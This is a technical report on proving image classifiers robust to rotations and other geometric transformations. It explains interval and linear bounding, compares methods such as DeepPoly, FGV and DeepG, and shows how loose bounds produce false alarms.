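# Incomplete certification of neural networks against rotations and other non-linear image transformations, and its false positives

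## What is being certified, and what a false positive is

Robustness certification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in a chosen set. The network is usually an image classifier, which uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each of several classes and returns the class with the highest score. Small changes to the image, sometimes just a modest rotation, can change that answer. This matters even without an attacker editing pixels, because a camera on a car or an aircraft rarely captures a traffic sign or a runway at exactly the angle in the training images.

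A certifier, or verifier, is the program that attempts the proof. The images that a rotation can produce form a curved set that is hard to describe exactly, so most certifiers use a larger, simpler set that contains it, which is called overapproximation. A proof for the larger set covers every rotated image, but the proof may fail solely because of images in that set that no rotation produces. A false positive is the alarm that the certifier then raises about a network that is in fact robust.

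### The property

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, write the property as

f(x) = f(τ(x, δ)) for every δ with 0 ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ ‖δmax‖

Here x is the original image, f(x) is the class the network assigns to it, τ is the transformation, and δ is the transformation parameter, one or more numbers that set how far the transformation goes. If τ is rotation and the limit is 30 degrees, the property holds when no rotation of x by up to 30 degrees changes the predicted class.

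The property concerns one image at a time, so researchers run a certifier over a set of test images and report a certified rate, the share for which it found a proof. The property also doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a network that reads a certain 3 as an 8 at every angle satisfies it. Researchers usually discard the images that the network gets wrong before any rotation, as Balunović, Baader and colleagues did in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. The range of angles has to be sensible too, because a 6 turned through 180 degrees is a 9, and a network that changes its answer there has made no mistake. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) notes that, for perturbations in general, too small a range reveals little about the network, and too large a range can make a change of answer reasonable.

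For computation, certifiers restate the property in terms of a margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network keeps its answer over the whole range of allowed rotations if the smallest margin in that range is above zero.

Testing many angles cannot prove that a network is right at every angle in a range, because the angle is a real number and the range contains infinitely many of them. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees. A network may be right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees and still fail somewhere between them. There are only finitely many shifts by whole pixels, so a program can check each one.

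### How a rotated image comes about

Software builds a rotated image one output pixel at a time, and it works backwards. Put the origin at the centre of the image. For the output pixel at position (u, v) and the angle φ, the program computes the point of the original image that the rotation carries to (u, v):

u₀ = u cos φ + v sin φ

v₀ = −u sin φ + v cos φ

Going backwards guarantees that every output pixel receives a value. The point (u₀, v₀) seldom falls exactly on an original pixel, however. It usually lies inside a small square cell with an original pixel at each corner, and the program blends the four corner values. The standard blend is bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction a of the way across the cell and a fraction b of the way up, the value is

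(1 − a)(1 − b)·p₀₀ + a(1 − b)·p₁₀ + (1 − a)b·p₀₁ + ab·p₁₁

where p₀₀ is the lower-left corner, p₁₀ the lower-right, p₀₁ the upper-left and p₁₁ the upper-right. A change of contrast and brightness may follow. It multiplies the blended value by one number and adds another. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, also clip the result so that it stays between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

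Balunović and colleagues calculate the value of one pixel in a rotated handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, using coordinates in which neighbouring pixels are two units apart. For a rotation by −45 degrees, the output pixel at (5, 1) takes its value from the point (2√2, 3√2), or about (2.83, 4.24), in the original image. Bilinear interpolation weights the four surrounding pixels, at (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5), by about 3, 35, 5 and 57 percent, which gives a value of about 0.30.

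The pixel curve is the value of a single output pixel as a function of the rotation angle, and certification against rotation is difficult largely because of this curve's shape. Balunović and colleagues sample the curve of the pixel at (5, 1) at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians (roughly 6 to 40 degrees) and obtain 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The value falls by 0.06 between 0.1 and 0.4 radians and by 0.48 between 0.4 and 0.7 radians.

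The curve bends for two reasons. The point (u₀, v₀) moves along a circular arc, so a and b change with the sine and cosine of the angle. The interpolation formula then multiplies a by b, which would bend the curve even if the point moved in a straight diagonal line. Kinks can occur where the point crosses from one cell into the next, because the blend switches to a different set of corner pixels. Both cells give the same value at the border, so the value does not jump, but its slope can change abruptly. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, describe the pixel value as continuous but in general not smooth.

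The problem is worst for pixels far from the centre. MNIST images measure 28 by 28 pixels, and a point 13 pixels from the centre travels almost 7 pixels along its arc during a 30-degree turn, crossing a cell border every pixel or so. A pixel's value can also rise and then fall during the transformation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) plots the value of one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while the camera swings sideways by 10 degrees, a transformation related to rotation. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey.

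### Why pixel noise is easier to describe

Most work on certification has dealt with pixel noise, where every pixel may change by up to ε, independently of the others. The possible images then form a box, which is described exactly by the lowest and highest value of each pixel. This box is called an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, or a "noise ball" here. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, so the possible images form an even simpler set, a straight line segment (with a corner where clipping applies).

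Rotation also has only one parameter, but the rotated images lie on a winding curve in a space with one dimension per pixel, 784 for MNIST. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) treats computing this set exactly as intractable and, like earlier work, encloses it in a simpler one.

An existing certifier could prove robustness to rotation by proving it for a noise ball that contains every rotated image, but a ball that large can make the property false. When a white digit on a black background is rotated far enough to move a stroke by its own width, some pixels go from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The ball's radius ε must then be close to 1, which allows every pixel to change by that much at once. Even at ε = 0.5, the ball around any image contains the uniformly grey image with every pixel at 0.5. This grey image is therefore in the balls around both a 3 and a 7, and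 the network can give it only one label. If the network classifies both digits correctly, the property is false for at least one of them, and no sound method can prove it.

Mohapatra and colleagues measured this loss for changes of hue, using a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they converted the hue change into a noise ball, the certifier could guarantee the network's answer for an average of about 0.2 degrees of turn on the colour wheel. Using a separate radius for each pixel raised this to 1.7 degrees, and working with the hue change itself raised it to 21 degrees. A search for actual misclassifications found one at about 87 degrees on average. The network was the same throughout, so the increase from 0.2 to 21 degrees came only from how the images were described. Pixel values change less linearly under rotation than under a change of hue, and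 there is no reason to expect a noise ball to work better for rotation.

A tighter set does not entirely remove the problem. The most common fast certifiers bound each step of the network by linear functions. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if such a certifier certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. They show two copies of a 3, rotated differently, whose average looks like an 8. A good network should classify that average as an 8, so no single pass can certify both copies of the 3, even though the network classifies each of them correctly.

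### Soundness, completeness and the three outcomes

A certifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. Overapproximation preserves soundness because the enclosing set contains all the rotated images, so a network that gives the same answer on the whole set also gives it on those images. Overapproximation loses completeness because the network may give the same answer on every rotated image but a different one elsewhere in the set, and the certifier then fails to certify a true property.

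Giving up completeness makes certification faster. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that complete verification is NP-complete even for noise balls, so the running time of every known complete method can grow very rapidly with network size. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would.

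A certifier can end in one of three ways:

- **Certified:** it has proved the property.
- **Refuted:** it has found a counterexample, an allowed transformation that changes the answer.
- **Undecided:** it has neither, because its bounds were too loose or its time ran out.

The yearly competition for these programs awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gives nothing for an undecided case, and deducts 150 points for a wrong result (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that the organisers can run through the network. The organisers also note that soundness is limited because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network computes with rounded numbers. The two can disagree very close to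 the boundary between two classes.

For rotations, a counterexample must also be an image that some allowed angle produces. The enclosing set may contain an image that the network misclassifies but that no allowed angle produces. Such an image is a spurious counterexample, and it leaves the rotation property undecided.

### Where the overapproximation enters

Certification against a geometric transformation has two steps, and each can add images or values that the transformation does not produce. The first step encloses the transformed images in a set that the certifier can handle, called the input enclosure. The second carries that set through the network layer by layer, usually enlarging it to keep the calculation manageable. Either enlargement alone can prevent a proof. A certifier that treats the layers exactly will still fail on robust cases if its input enclosure is loose, which is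 why Yuan and colleagues argue that complete certification needs an exact description of the inputs. They obtain one with a generative model, a network that produces images.

Both steps use the same two kinds of bound. Interval bounds give each quantity one lowest and one highest value that hold at every angle. For the pixel at (5, 1), the interval must cover at least 0.44 to 0.98. Intervals also don't capture how pixels vary together. One pixel may take its value at −30 degrees while its neighbour takes its value at +30, so the enclosure contains pictures that match no rotation.

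Linear bounds let the floor and the ceiling slope with the angle θ:

A·θ + B ≤ pixel value ≤ A′·θ + B′

An interval is a pair of linear bounds whose slopes are both zero. For the same pixel, Balunović and colleagues compute the lower bound 0.97 − 0.9θ, with θ in radians. At 0.1 radians this bound is 0.88, whereas an interval's lower bound can be at most 0.44. Linear bounds also preserve part of the relationship between pixels, because every pixel's bounds depend on the same θ.

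### What "false positive" means

After both steps, the certifier has a lower bound on the smallest margin. Suppose the true smallest margin is 2, so the network is robust, but the looseness accumulated over the two steps lowers the computed bound to −1. The certifier then cannot issue a certificate. Yuan and colleagues call this a false positive, meaning that the network is safe but the certifier treats it as "unknown/unsafe". "Positive" here refers to the alarm. Throughout this report, the term covers both undecided results and reports of danger when the property is in fact true.

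In an experiment by Balunović and colleagues, most of the false positives can be proved. They ran the same verifier with two input enclosures on an MNIST network, for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. It certified 7.1 percent of the correctly classified images with interval bounds and 87.8 percent with linear bounds. Both methods are sound, so at least 80 percent of the images were robust but could not be certified with interval bounds. For the 12 percent that linear bounds did not certify, an attack that tried 100 random rotations per image found no misclassifications, which suggests more false positives but does not prove them.

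Other researchers use these terms differently, so a reader comparing papers can easily mistake a false alarm for a false certificate. Li and colleagues count a correct certificate as a true positive, so their false negative is a robust image without a certificate and their false positive is a wrong certificate, which is far more serious. Yuan and colleagues count the alarm as the positive, which reverses the two terms. Yang and colleagues also call a wrong certificate a false negative when they object to probabilistic certifiers, which accept a small chance of one. Meng and colleagues use the terms inconsistently within one survey, describing false positives as the false alarms that a sound method may tolerate but elsewhere calling a spurious counterexample a false negative.

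*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, uses the term in yet another sense, for a counterexample that satisfies the formal definition but that a human expert would not count as an error. In one example, the verifier alters the pixels of a 0 until the network reads a 6, and the altered image looks like a 6. The researchers used a panel of other classifiers in place of the expert and examined 695 counterexamples for one MNIST network under pixel noise. The panel marked 48 of them, or 6.9 percent, as false positives. When the researchers checked the panel's decisions by eye, the count rose to 79.

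In these cases the verifier's result is correct, since the network does change its answer within the permitted range. The property is wrong because it requires a single label for images that could reasonably have two. Tighter bounds would not remove any of those 79 cases, whereas tight enough bounds do remove a false positive in Yuan and colleagues' sense.

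## Bounding the transformed images one operation at a time

The first certifiers for rotation took the program that rotates an image and ran it on ranges instead of single numbers. They bounded the result of each operation, from the sine of the angle to the final blend, before starting the next. This is simple and fast, but each operation can add values that no rotation produces, and later operations then start from ranges that are too wide.

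### Running a rotation on intervals

Interval arithmetic has a rule for each operation that computes the output interval from the input intervals. The rule for addition, for example, is [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. For angles between 0 and 30 degrees, the sine lies in [0, 0.5] and the cosine in [0.87, 1], and the program derives every later interval from these two.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) used interval arithmetic in the first proof that a network is robust to rotations with interpolation. Its verifier, DeepPoly, carries bounds through the layers of a network. To certify a rotation, Singh and colleagues gave DeepPoly a box of images, with one interval for each pixel of the rotated image. Balunović and colleagues later used DeepPoly in their experiments.

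Their rotation program blends pixels a little differently from the bilinear formula. Each original pixel near the point (u₀, v₀) has the weight max(0, 1 − d), where d is its distance from the point, and the program divides the weighted sum by the total weight. The interval version does the following for each output pixel:

1. Compute intervals for u₀ and v₀ from the range of angles.
2. List every cell of the original image in which the point could lie.
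3. For each cell, narrow the intervals for u₀ and v₀ to that cell and bound the blended value in two ways. One applies interval arithmetic to the weights and pixel values. The other uses the fact that a weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged. Keep the overlap of the two intervals.
4. Take the smallest interval that contains the results for all the cells.

The same procedure works if the original pixels are themselves intervals, so it can also cover a little pixel noise before the rotation.

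### How the looseness builds up

The first loss of precision occurs in the coordinates. For the output pixel 10 pixels to the right of the centre and 10 above it, u₀ = 10 cos φ + 10 sin φ rises from 10 to 13.7 as the rotation angle φ grows from 0 to 30 degrees. Interval arithmetic gives [8.7, 15], because it adds the smallest cosine to the smallest sine and the largest cosine to the largest sine, although the values in each pair occur at opposite ends of the angle range. The interval for v₀, [3.7, 10], happens to be exact.

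Together, the two intervals form a square with sides of about 6.3 pixels. The point moves along an arc 14.1 pixels from the centre, but one corner of the square is 18 pixels away. The bounds on the output pixel therefore have to allow for parts of the image that the point never reaches.

Blending pixel values is a second source of imprecision. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 3-by-3 image that grows or shrinks by up to 2 percent. Its top left pixel has the value 0.55, and the three pixels around it have the values 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. To bound the top left pixel's new value, interval arithmetic gives its old value a weight between 0.96 and 1, the two adjacent pixels weights of up to 0.02 each, and the diagonal pixel a weight of at most 0.0004. The resulting interval is [0.53, 0.57].

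A value of 0.57 is impossible, since none of the four pixels is brighter than 0.55. The upper bound is too high because interval arithmetic sets every weight to its maximum at once, and the weights then add up to 1.04. The second calculation in step 3 of Singh and colleagues' procedure would remove this error, because it caps the blend at the value of the brightest pixel.

Even the tightest possible intervals lose the relation between pixels. For example, when a single pixel with the value 1 on a black background moves left by t, where t lies between 0 and 1, bilinear interpolation gives the left neighbour the value t and leaves 1 − t at the original position. If a network's margin is the sum of these two pixels minus 0.5, the margin is always 0.5 because the sum is always 1, so the network is robust.

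The exact interval for each pixel is [0, 1]. The smallest sum of two numbers from these intervals is 0, so the certifier computes a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin and raises a false alarm. The bound corresponds to an image in which both pixels are black, which no shift can produce. If the certifier keeps both pixels as expressions in t, it obtains t + (1 − t) − 0.5 = 0.5 and the proof succeeds. Intervals can also work on narrower ranges of t. For a range of width w, the lower bound is 0.5 − w, so dividing the original range into three equal pieces is enough for the proof to succeed.

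An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows both kinds of loss, within each pixel's interval and between pixels. They tried to prove that a small MNIST network recognises one particular image of a 3 after pixel noise of up to 0.001 and a rotation by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. They divided this range into equal parts and built one box of images for each part. To tighten a box, they could divide its part further, run interval arithmetic on each smaller part, and take the smallest box containing all the results.

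| Boxes given to DeepPoly | Angle ranges merged into each box | Total time | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 seconds | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 seconds | No |
| 220 | 1 | 5 minutes 52 seconds | No |
| 220 | 300 | 7 minutes 59 seconds | Yes |

In the second attempt, each small range covered about a hundredth of a degree, so the intervals were close to the tightest possible. The proof still failed, because a single box around all the rotations contains too many images that aren't rotations of the original. The third attempt used a separate box for each half degree, but interval arithmetic over half a degree was too loose for some pixels. The proof succeeded only with both refinements, and took eight minutes for one image and a network with 610 hidden neurons.

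### Making the transformation part of the network

A certifier can keep track of the transformation parameter by treating the transformation as the first part of the network. Mohapatra and colleagues do this in a tool called Semantify-NN. Let gₓ(θ) be the image that results from applying the transformation with parameter θ to the image x, and let f be the classifier. Semantify-NN certifies the combined network

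f(gₓ(θ))

whose only input is θ. The pixel values of x become constants inside the added layers. The allowed inputs now form a plain range, such as −30 to 30 degrees, which is a noise ball with one dimension instead of 784. Verifiers designed for pixel noise can process the combined network, as long as they have linear lower and upper bounds for each function in the added layers. In the example of the moving bright pixel, the added layer computes t and 1 − t, and a verifier with linear bounds obtains the correct margin of 0.5.

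The construction works best for transformations that ordinary network operations can reproduce exactly. The most common such operation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose that a contrast change c and a brightness change b turn a pixel value p into z = (1 + c)p + b. Clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 then gives

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

A change of hue also has an exact form. Let h be the position on the colour wheel, measured from 0 to 6. The red component is at full strength from 0 to 1, falls to zero between 1 and 2, stays there until 4, and returns to full strength between 4 and 5. Four ReLUs reproduce this:

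1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

The added layers therefore introduce no looseness themselves for hue, although the verifier may still bound the ReLUs loosely. This construction explains the large gain in the hue experiment described earlier.

Rotation has no such exact form. The blending weights depend on θ, and the weight of a given original pixel is zero for most angles but can rise as high as 1 and fall back within a narrow range. Mohapatra and colleagues treat each weight as a new function of θ and bound it with straight lines, which cannot fit such a spike closely. They found the bounds very loose even over a range of 2 degrees.

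Without splitting the range of rotation angles, Semantify-NN certified an average of only 0.6 degrees for one MNIST network and less than 0.01 degrees for two CIFAR-10 networks. A search over a grid of angles found the first misclassifications at an average of about 51 degrees for the MNIST network and at 38 and 31 degrees for the CIFAR-10 networks. Loose bounds caused much of this gap. With the range divided into many small pieces, the same tool certified 46 degrees for the MNIST network and 15 and 11 degrees for the CIFAR-10 networks.

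### Why certifiers do not keep every relation

In principle, a certifier could use a polyhedron to record all the linear relations between pixels. A polyhedron is a set described by any number of linear inequalities, each involving any number of variables. In the example of the moving bright pixel, it can include the constraint that the two pixels add up to 1, which rules out the image where both are black.

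The difficulty is the number of inequalities. If each of n quantities has two lower bounds, their sum has 2ⁿ possible lower bounds, one for each way of choosing a bound for every quantity. With 20 quantities that is more than a million, and the next operation has to work with all of them. Balunović and colleagues note that the worst-case running time of full polyhedra is exponential in the number of variables. Every pixel of the transformed image is a variable, so even a small MNIST image has 784 variables.

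DeepPoly avoids this growth by keeping only one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and an interval for each quantity. Balunović and colleagues wrote rules for bounding the additions and multiplications in a geometric transformation this way, which let them carry linear bounds from the parameter to the pixels. These bounds are much tighter than intervals, but bounding each operation separately still loses precision.

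Multiplication shows why, for example when the bright pixel moves diagonally, by t to the left and t upwards. Its left neighbour receives the value t(1 − t), which is never more than 0.25. A standard rule for multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1 is that the product is no larger than either number, so the upper bound is either t or 1 − t. At t = 0.5 both equal 0.5, twice the true value. A method that examines the whole expression t(1 − t) can use the constant 0.25 as its upper bound.

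DeepG, the main method of Balunović and colleagues, takes this second approach and fits one pair of linear bounds to the whole pixel curve. On three transformations, they compared it with intervals and with their own polyhedral rules. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each method certified.

| Transformation | Intervals | Polyhedral rules | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
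| Shift by up to 0.25 pixels | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| Scaling by up to 4 percent | 0 | 23 | 75 |
| Shearing by up to 10 percent | 0 | 12 | 38 |

Shearing slides each row of the image sideways in proportion to the row's height in the image. For the quarter-pixel shift, DeepG's certificates show that the polyhedral rules produced false positives on at least 76 percent of the images. Keeping the parameter improved on intervals in all three cases, but bounding the whole transformation at once brought a larger improvement each time.

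Intervals certify no images in some cases but do better in others. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the same researchers certified 19 percent of the images against scaling by up to 20 percent with intervals, and 71 percent with DeepG. The result depends on the network and on how finely the certifier divides the range.

### What the speed makes possible

Interval arithmetic takes so little computation that a certifier can make up for much of its looseness by dividing the range into very many pieces. Yang and colleagues designed their fast geometric verifier, FGV, to do this on a graphics processor (GPU), which can do thousands of simple calculations at once.

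For a given range of angles, FGV first computes intervals for the coordinates u₀ and v₀ of all output pixels at once. It then computes an interval for the bilinear weight of every original pixel in every output pixel. An MNIST image has 784 × 784 such weights, or about 615,000, but typically more than 99.5 percent of them are zero because each point has only a few original pixels near it. FGV stores only the nonzero weights, along with the row and column of the original pixel each one applies to and the number of weights for each output pixel. Finally, it multiplies the stored weights by the pixel values and adds up the products for each output pixel.

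Only the final step involves the image itself. The weights depend on the size of the image and the range of angles, so FGV computes them once and uses them for a whole batch of images. It bounded the rotations of 256 MNIST images in 0.0029 seconds, whereas Semantify-NN's procedure took 33 seconds. Part of this difference is due to hardware, because Semantify-NN's code runs one step at a time on a CPU. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, Yang and colleagues divided the range into 100,000 pieces of 0.0002 degrees each, and FGV checked them all in less than half a second per image.

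But small pieces are not always enough. Cohen and colleagues ran FGV for the same range of rotations on a CIFAR-10 network that Balunović and colleagues had trained without FGV. With pieces of 0.0002 degrees, FGV certified 19 percent of the test images. With pieces a tenth as wide, it certified 23 percent. With pieces a hundredth as wide, it still certified 23 percent and took more than seven minutes per image. Cohen and colleagues' own method, Super-DeepG, which bounds the whole transformation at once, certified 65 percent with pieces of 1 degree and took 1.9 seconds per image.

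The input enclosure only partly explains this difference, because FGV also uses intervals inside the network, where Super-DeepG uses linear bounds. Rounding may explain why the rate stopped rising. In exact arithmetic, the intervals would converge to a single image as the pieces shrank, but the narrowest pieces were only about 0.00000003 radians wide, smaller than the rounding error of single-precision numbers near 1.

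FGV does far better on networks that Yang and colleagues trained specifically for it. When Cohen and colleagues tested one of these networks on MNIST, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 94 percent of the images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but FGV took 0.002 seconds per image while Super-DeepG took 0.17. On CIFAR-10, both tools certified 63 percent of the images and took about one second per image.

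Such training requires a fast enclosure, because the program has to compute new bounds for every batch of training images. MNIST's 60,000 training images make 235 batches of 256. At 33 seconds per batch, Semantify-NN's procedure would add more than two hours to each pass through the training set, and Yang and colleagues make 100 passes. With FGV, a pass takes about 3.5 seconds, including the updates to the network.

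## Bounding the whole transformation at once

DeepG can fit one straight line below the whole pixel curve and one above it because a program can compute the pixel's value at any single angle. Later methods build on this idea by using several lines, computing the lines faster, or extending it to camera motion and to deformations in which each pixel moves separately.

### DeepG's three steps

Balunović and colleagues define the best lower line as the one that never rises above the pixel curve and has the smallest average gap to it. If p(φ) is the pixel's value at angle φ, the task is to choose A and B so as to

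minimise the average of p(φ) − (A·φ + B)

subject to A·φ + B ≤ p(φ) for every φ in the range

The constraint covers infinitely many angles, so DeepG first solves the problem for a few sampled angles and then corrects the answer. It finds the upper line in the same way, with the directions reversed.

The first step picks random angles and enforces the constraint only there. The average gap and the constraints are then linear in A and B, which makes this a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. For the pixel at (5, 1) and angles from 0 to π/4 (45 degrees), the five samples given earlier run from 0.98 at 0.1 radians to 0.44 at 0.7 radians. The linear program returns the line

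1.07 − 0.90φ

The average gap is the average of the five pixel values minus the line's height at the average angle, 0.38 radians. The best line is therefore the one that is highest at 0.38 radians without rising above any sample. The samples bulge upwards, so this line passes through the first and last samples.

The line is not yet a valid bound. At φ = 0 its height is 1.07, but no pixel can be brighter than 1, so the line is at least 0.07 too high there.

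The second step bounds the largest violation, which is the highest value that

f(φ) = 1.07 − 0.90φ − p(φ)

reaches anywhere in the range. More samples alone could not settle this, because f might rise between them. DeepG relies on the fact that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness never exceeds some number L. In a piece of the range with width w, no angle is further than w/2 from the midpoint, so f cannot exceed its value at the midpoint by more than L·w/2.

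The search for the maximum is a form of branch and bound:

1. Compute this upper bound for the whole range.
2. Split the piece with the highest upper bound, and compute new bounds for the parts.
3. Discard every piece whose upper bound is at most ε above the largest value of f found so far, where ε is a tolerance that the user chooses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no piece is left.

With ε = 0.02, the search returns 0.08 for the example pixel, which guarantees that the largest violation lies between 0.08 and 0.10. The third step lowers the line by the sum of the two numbers. Since 1.07 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.97, the sound lower bound is

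0.97 − 0.90φ

DeepG computes L by running interval arithmetic on the derivative of f. These intervals are loose too, but the looseness does much less harm. If L is too high, the search takes longer because it must split the range into more pieces, but its result is still within ε of the true maximum. The intervals also save work when they show that f only rises or only falls within a piece, because the maximum is then at one end and DeepG evaluates f there.

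### What "asymptotically optimal" promises

Balunović and colleagues prove that their bounds are asymptotically optimal. For any δ > 0, with enough samples, the average gap of DeepG's line is, with high probability, within δ + ε of the smallest gap any sound line can have. An unlucky set of samples gives a looser line, but the second and third steps make the line sound whatever the samples are.

The theorem guarantees the best straight-line bounds, but even these can be inexact. In the earlier example of a bright pixel moving diagonally, the value of its left neighbour is t(1 − t), which rises from 0 to 0.25 and falls back to 0. The best lower and upper lines are the constants 0 and 0.25. The enclosure therefore allows the value 0.25 at t = 0, where the true value is 0, and taking more samples in DeepG doesn't change this.

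"Best" also refers to the average gap, not to whether the proof succeeds. For a single parameter, the line with the smallest average gap is the one closest to the curve at the middle of the range, because a line's average height over the range is its height at the middle. If a network's margin is smallest at one end of the range, a line that is tighter there could allow a proof that DeepG's line does not.

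Balunović and colleagues tested how quickly the bounds approach the optimum, using rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction combined with scaling of up to 5 percent. In the table, the gap is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds, and the time is how long they took to compute.

| Tolerance ε | Samples | Certified (percent) | Average gap | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
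| 0.1 | 100 | 54.8 | 0.032 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 96.5 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 97.8 | 0.006 | 4.9 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 98.2 | 0.005 | 46.1 |

The first two rows use the same number of samples, but reducing the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.01 took a tenth of a second more and raised the certified rate by almost 42 percentage points. At least that share of the images were therefore false positives at the tolerance of 0.1. The tolerance has such a large effect because the third step moves each line by the full ε, even when a smaller shift would be enough. The settings in the last row took 38 times as long as those in the second and added less than 2 points. By then the average gap had almost stopped shrinking, which suggests that most of the remaining gap came from using straight lines to bound a curve.

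Computing the bounds also takes little time compared with verifying a large network. For a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepG needed about 25 seconds per image, and the verifier then took 528 seconds. The verifier certified 91.1 percent of the images with DeepG's bounds, compared with 1.3 percent with interval bounds.

### Several lines for each bound

Batten and colleagues replace each single line with several. Their lower bound is the highest of q lines at each angle, and their upper bound is the lowest of q lines:

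max(A₁θ + B₁, …, A_qθ + B_q) ≤ pixel value ≤ min(A′₁θ + B′₁, …, A′_qθ + B′_q)

For the curve t(1 − t), two lines can replace the constant 0.25 as the upper bound. One is 0.0625 + 0.5t, which touches the curve at t = 0.25, and the other is its mirror image, which touches at t = 0.75. The area between the upper and lower bounds falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. However, the new upper bound rises to 0.31 at t = 0.5, where the two lines meet, so the new enclosure does not lie inside the old one even though its area is smaller.

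The enclosure is still convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Each line allows all the points on one side of it, which form a convex set, and the enclosure is the intersection of these sets, which is also convex. A verifier can add each line as one more linear inequality. If the lower bound followed a hump in the curve, the verifier would have to consider separate cases.

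Convexity also limits how tight the enclosure can become. Any convex set that contains the curve contains its convex hull, the smallest convex set around it. The curve t(1 − t) starts and ends at 0, so the hull includes the segment joining its endpoints, and the lower bound has to stay at 0 however many lines it uses. Adding upper lines can reduce the area only to about 0.17, the area of the hull. Splitting the range of t at 0.5 raises the lower bound, because neither half has to contain that segment.

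The same limit applies to whole images. In the experiments of Mohapatra and colleagues, the average of two rotated 3s looks like an 8, and every convex enclosure of the rotated images contains that average. Bounding each pixel separately usually makes the enclosure larger than the convex hull of the images, even with unlimited lines. For example, two pixels with identical curves have equal values in every rotated image, but separate bounds allow the values to differ.

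Finding the best set of lines is difficult because the program has to choose the lines and the part of the range each one covers together. Batten and colleagues fix the parts first. For each part, a linear program then finds the line with the smallest average gap to the curve there, but the line has to bound the samples from the whole range. Otherwise, a line that fits one part well could cut through the curve in another.

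Batten and colleagues use two lines in their experiments. To place the break in a lower bound, they fit single lines as DeepG does, then choose the sampled angle at which the curve lies furthest below the upper line. Lipschitz optimisation then makes the result sound. The pixel curve has no slope at a kink, but they prove that the steepest slope elsewhere is a valid Lipschitz constant L. They therefore bound the slope separately in each cell that the point may cross and use the largest value.

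Two lines help most when the curve has a single sharp corner. If the curve has many corners, the two lines become almost parallel, since both have to stay on the same side of every corner. For rotation, the relative reduction in area compared with single lines kept growing up to 15 degrees, the end of the tested range. For scaling, the reduction peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined.

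Batten and colleagues also compared certified rates with DeepG's published results. They used VENUS, a verifier that represents the network exactly, whereas DeepG's results came from the looser DeepPoly. They ran VENUS with both single and double lines, which separates the effect of the verifier from that of the second line. The table gives percentages of correctly classified images.

| Transformation | DeepG with DeepPoly | Single lines with VENUS | Double lines with VENUS |
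|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation by up to 30 degrees | 87.8 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by up to 2 degrees and shearing by up to 2 percent | 54.2 | 65.0 | 66.0 |

On CIFAR-10, almost all of the improvement came with the new verifier, which also received the limits 0 and 1 for every pixel. The second line added one percentage point. Both tests divided the range into small parts, where the curves are nearly straight and a second line has little to improve. When the researchers certified rotations of up to 10 degrees without dividing the range, the second line raised the certification rate from 20 to 48 percent on a small convolutional network.

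The method was designed for this setting. Dividing the range requires a verifier run for each part, whereas adding lines requires only some small linear programs and a single run. With an exact verifier, which may take many minutes per run, this can save a lot of time.

### Replacing the searches with formulas

DeepG solves a linear program and runs a search for every pixel. Both take a varying number of steps, which makes them hard to run for thousands of pixels at once on a GPU. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, replaces them with fixed calculations that are the same for every pixel.

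The first calculation uses the fact that the best line below a set of samples touches at least one of them. If it touched none, raising it slightly would reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore considers each sample in turn and finds the best line through it:

- For every sample to the right, the line's slope can be at most the slope of the segment to that sample.
- For every sample to the left, the line's slope has to be at least the slope of the segment to that sample.
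- Of the slopes that satisfy both conditions, the best is the one that makes the line highest at the average angle.

Super-DeepG then keeps the line with the smallest average gap. For the five samples of the pixel at (5, 1), any line through one of the three middle samples passes above the first or last sample. The first and last samples both give a slope of −0.90, and so the same line as DeepG's linear program, 1.07 − 0.90φ.

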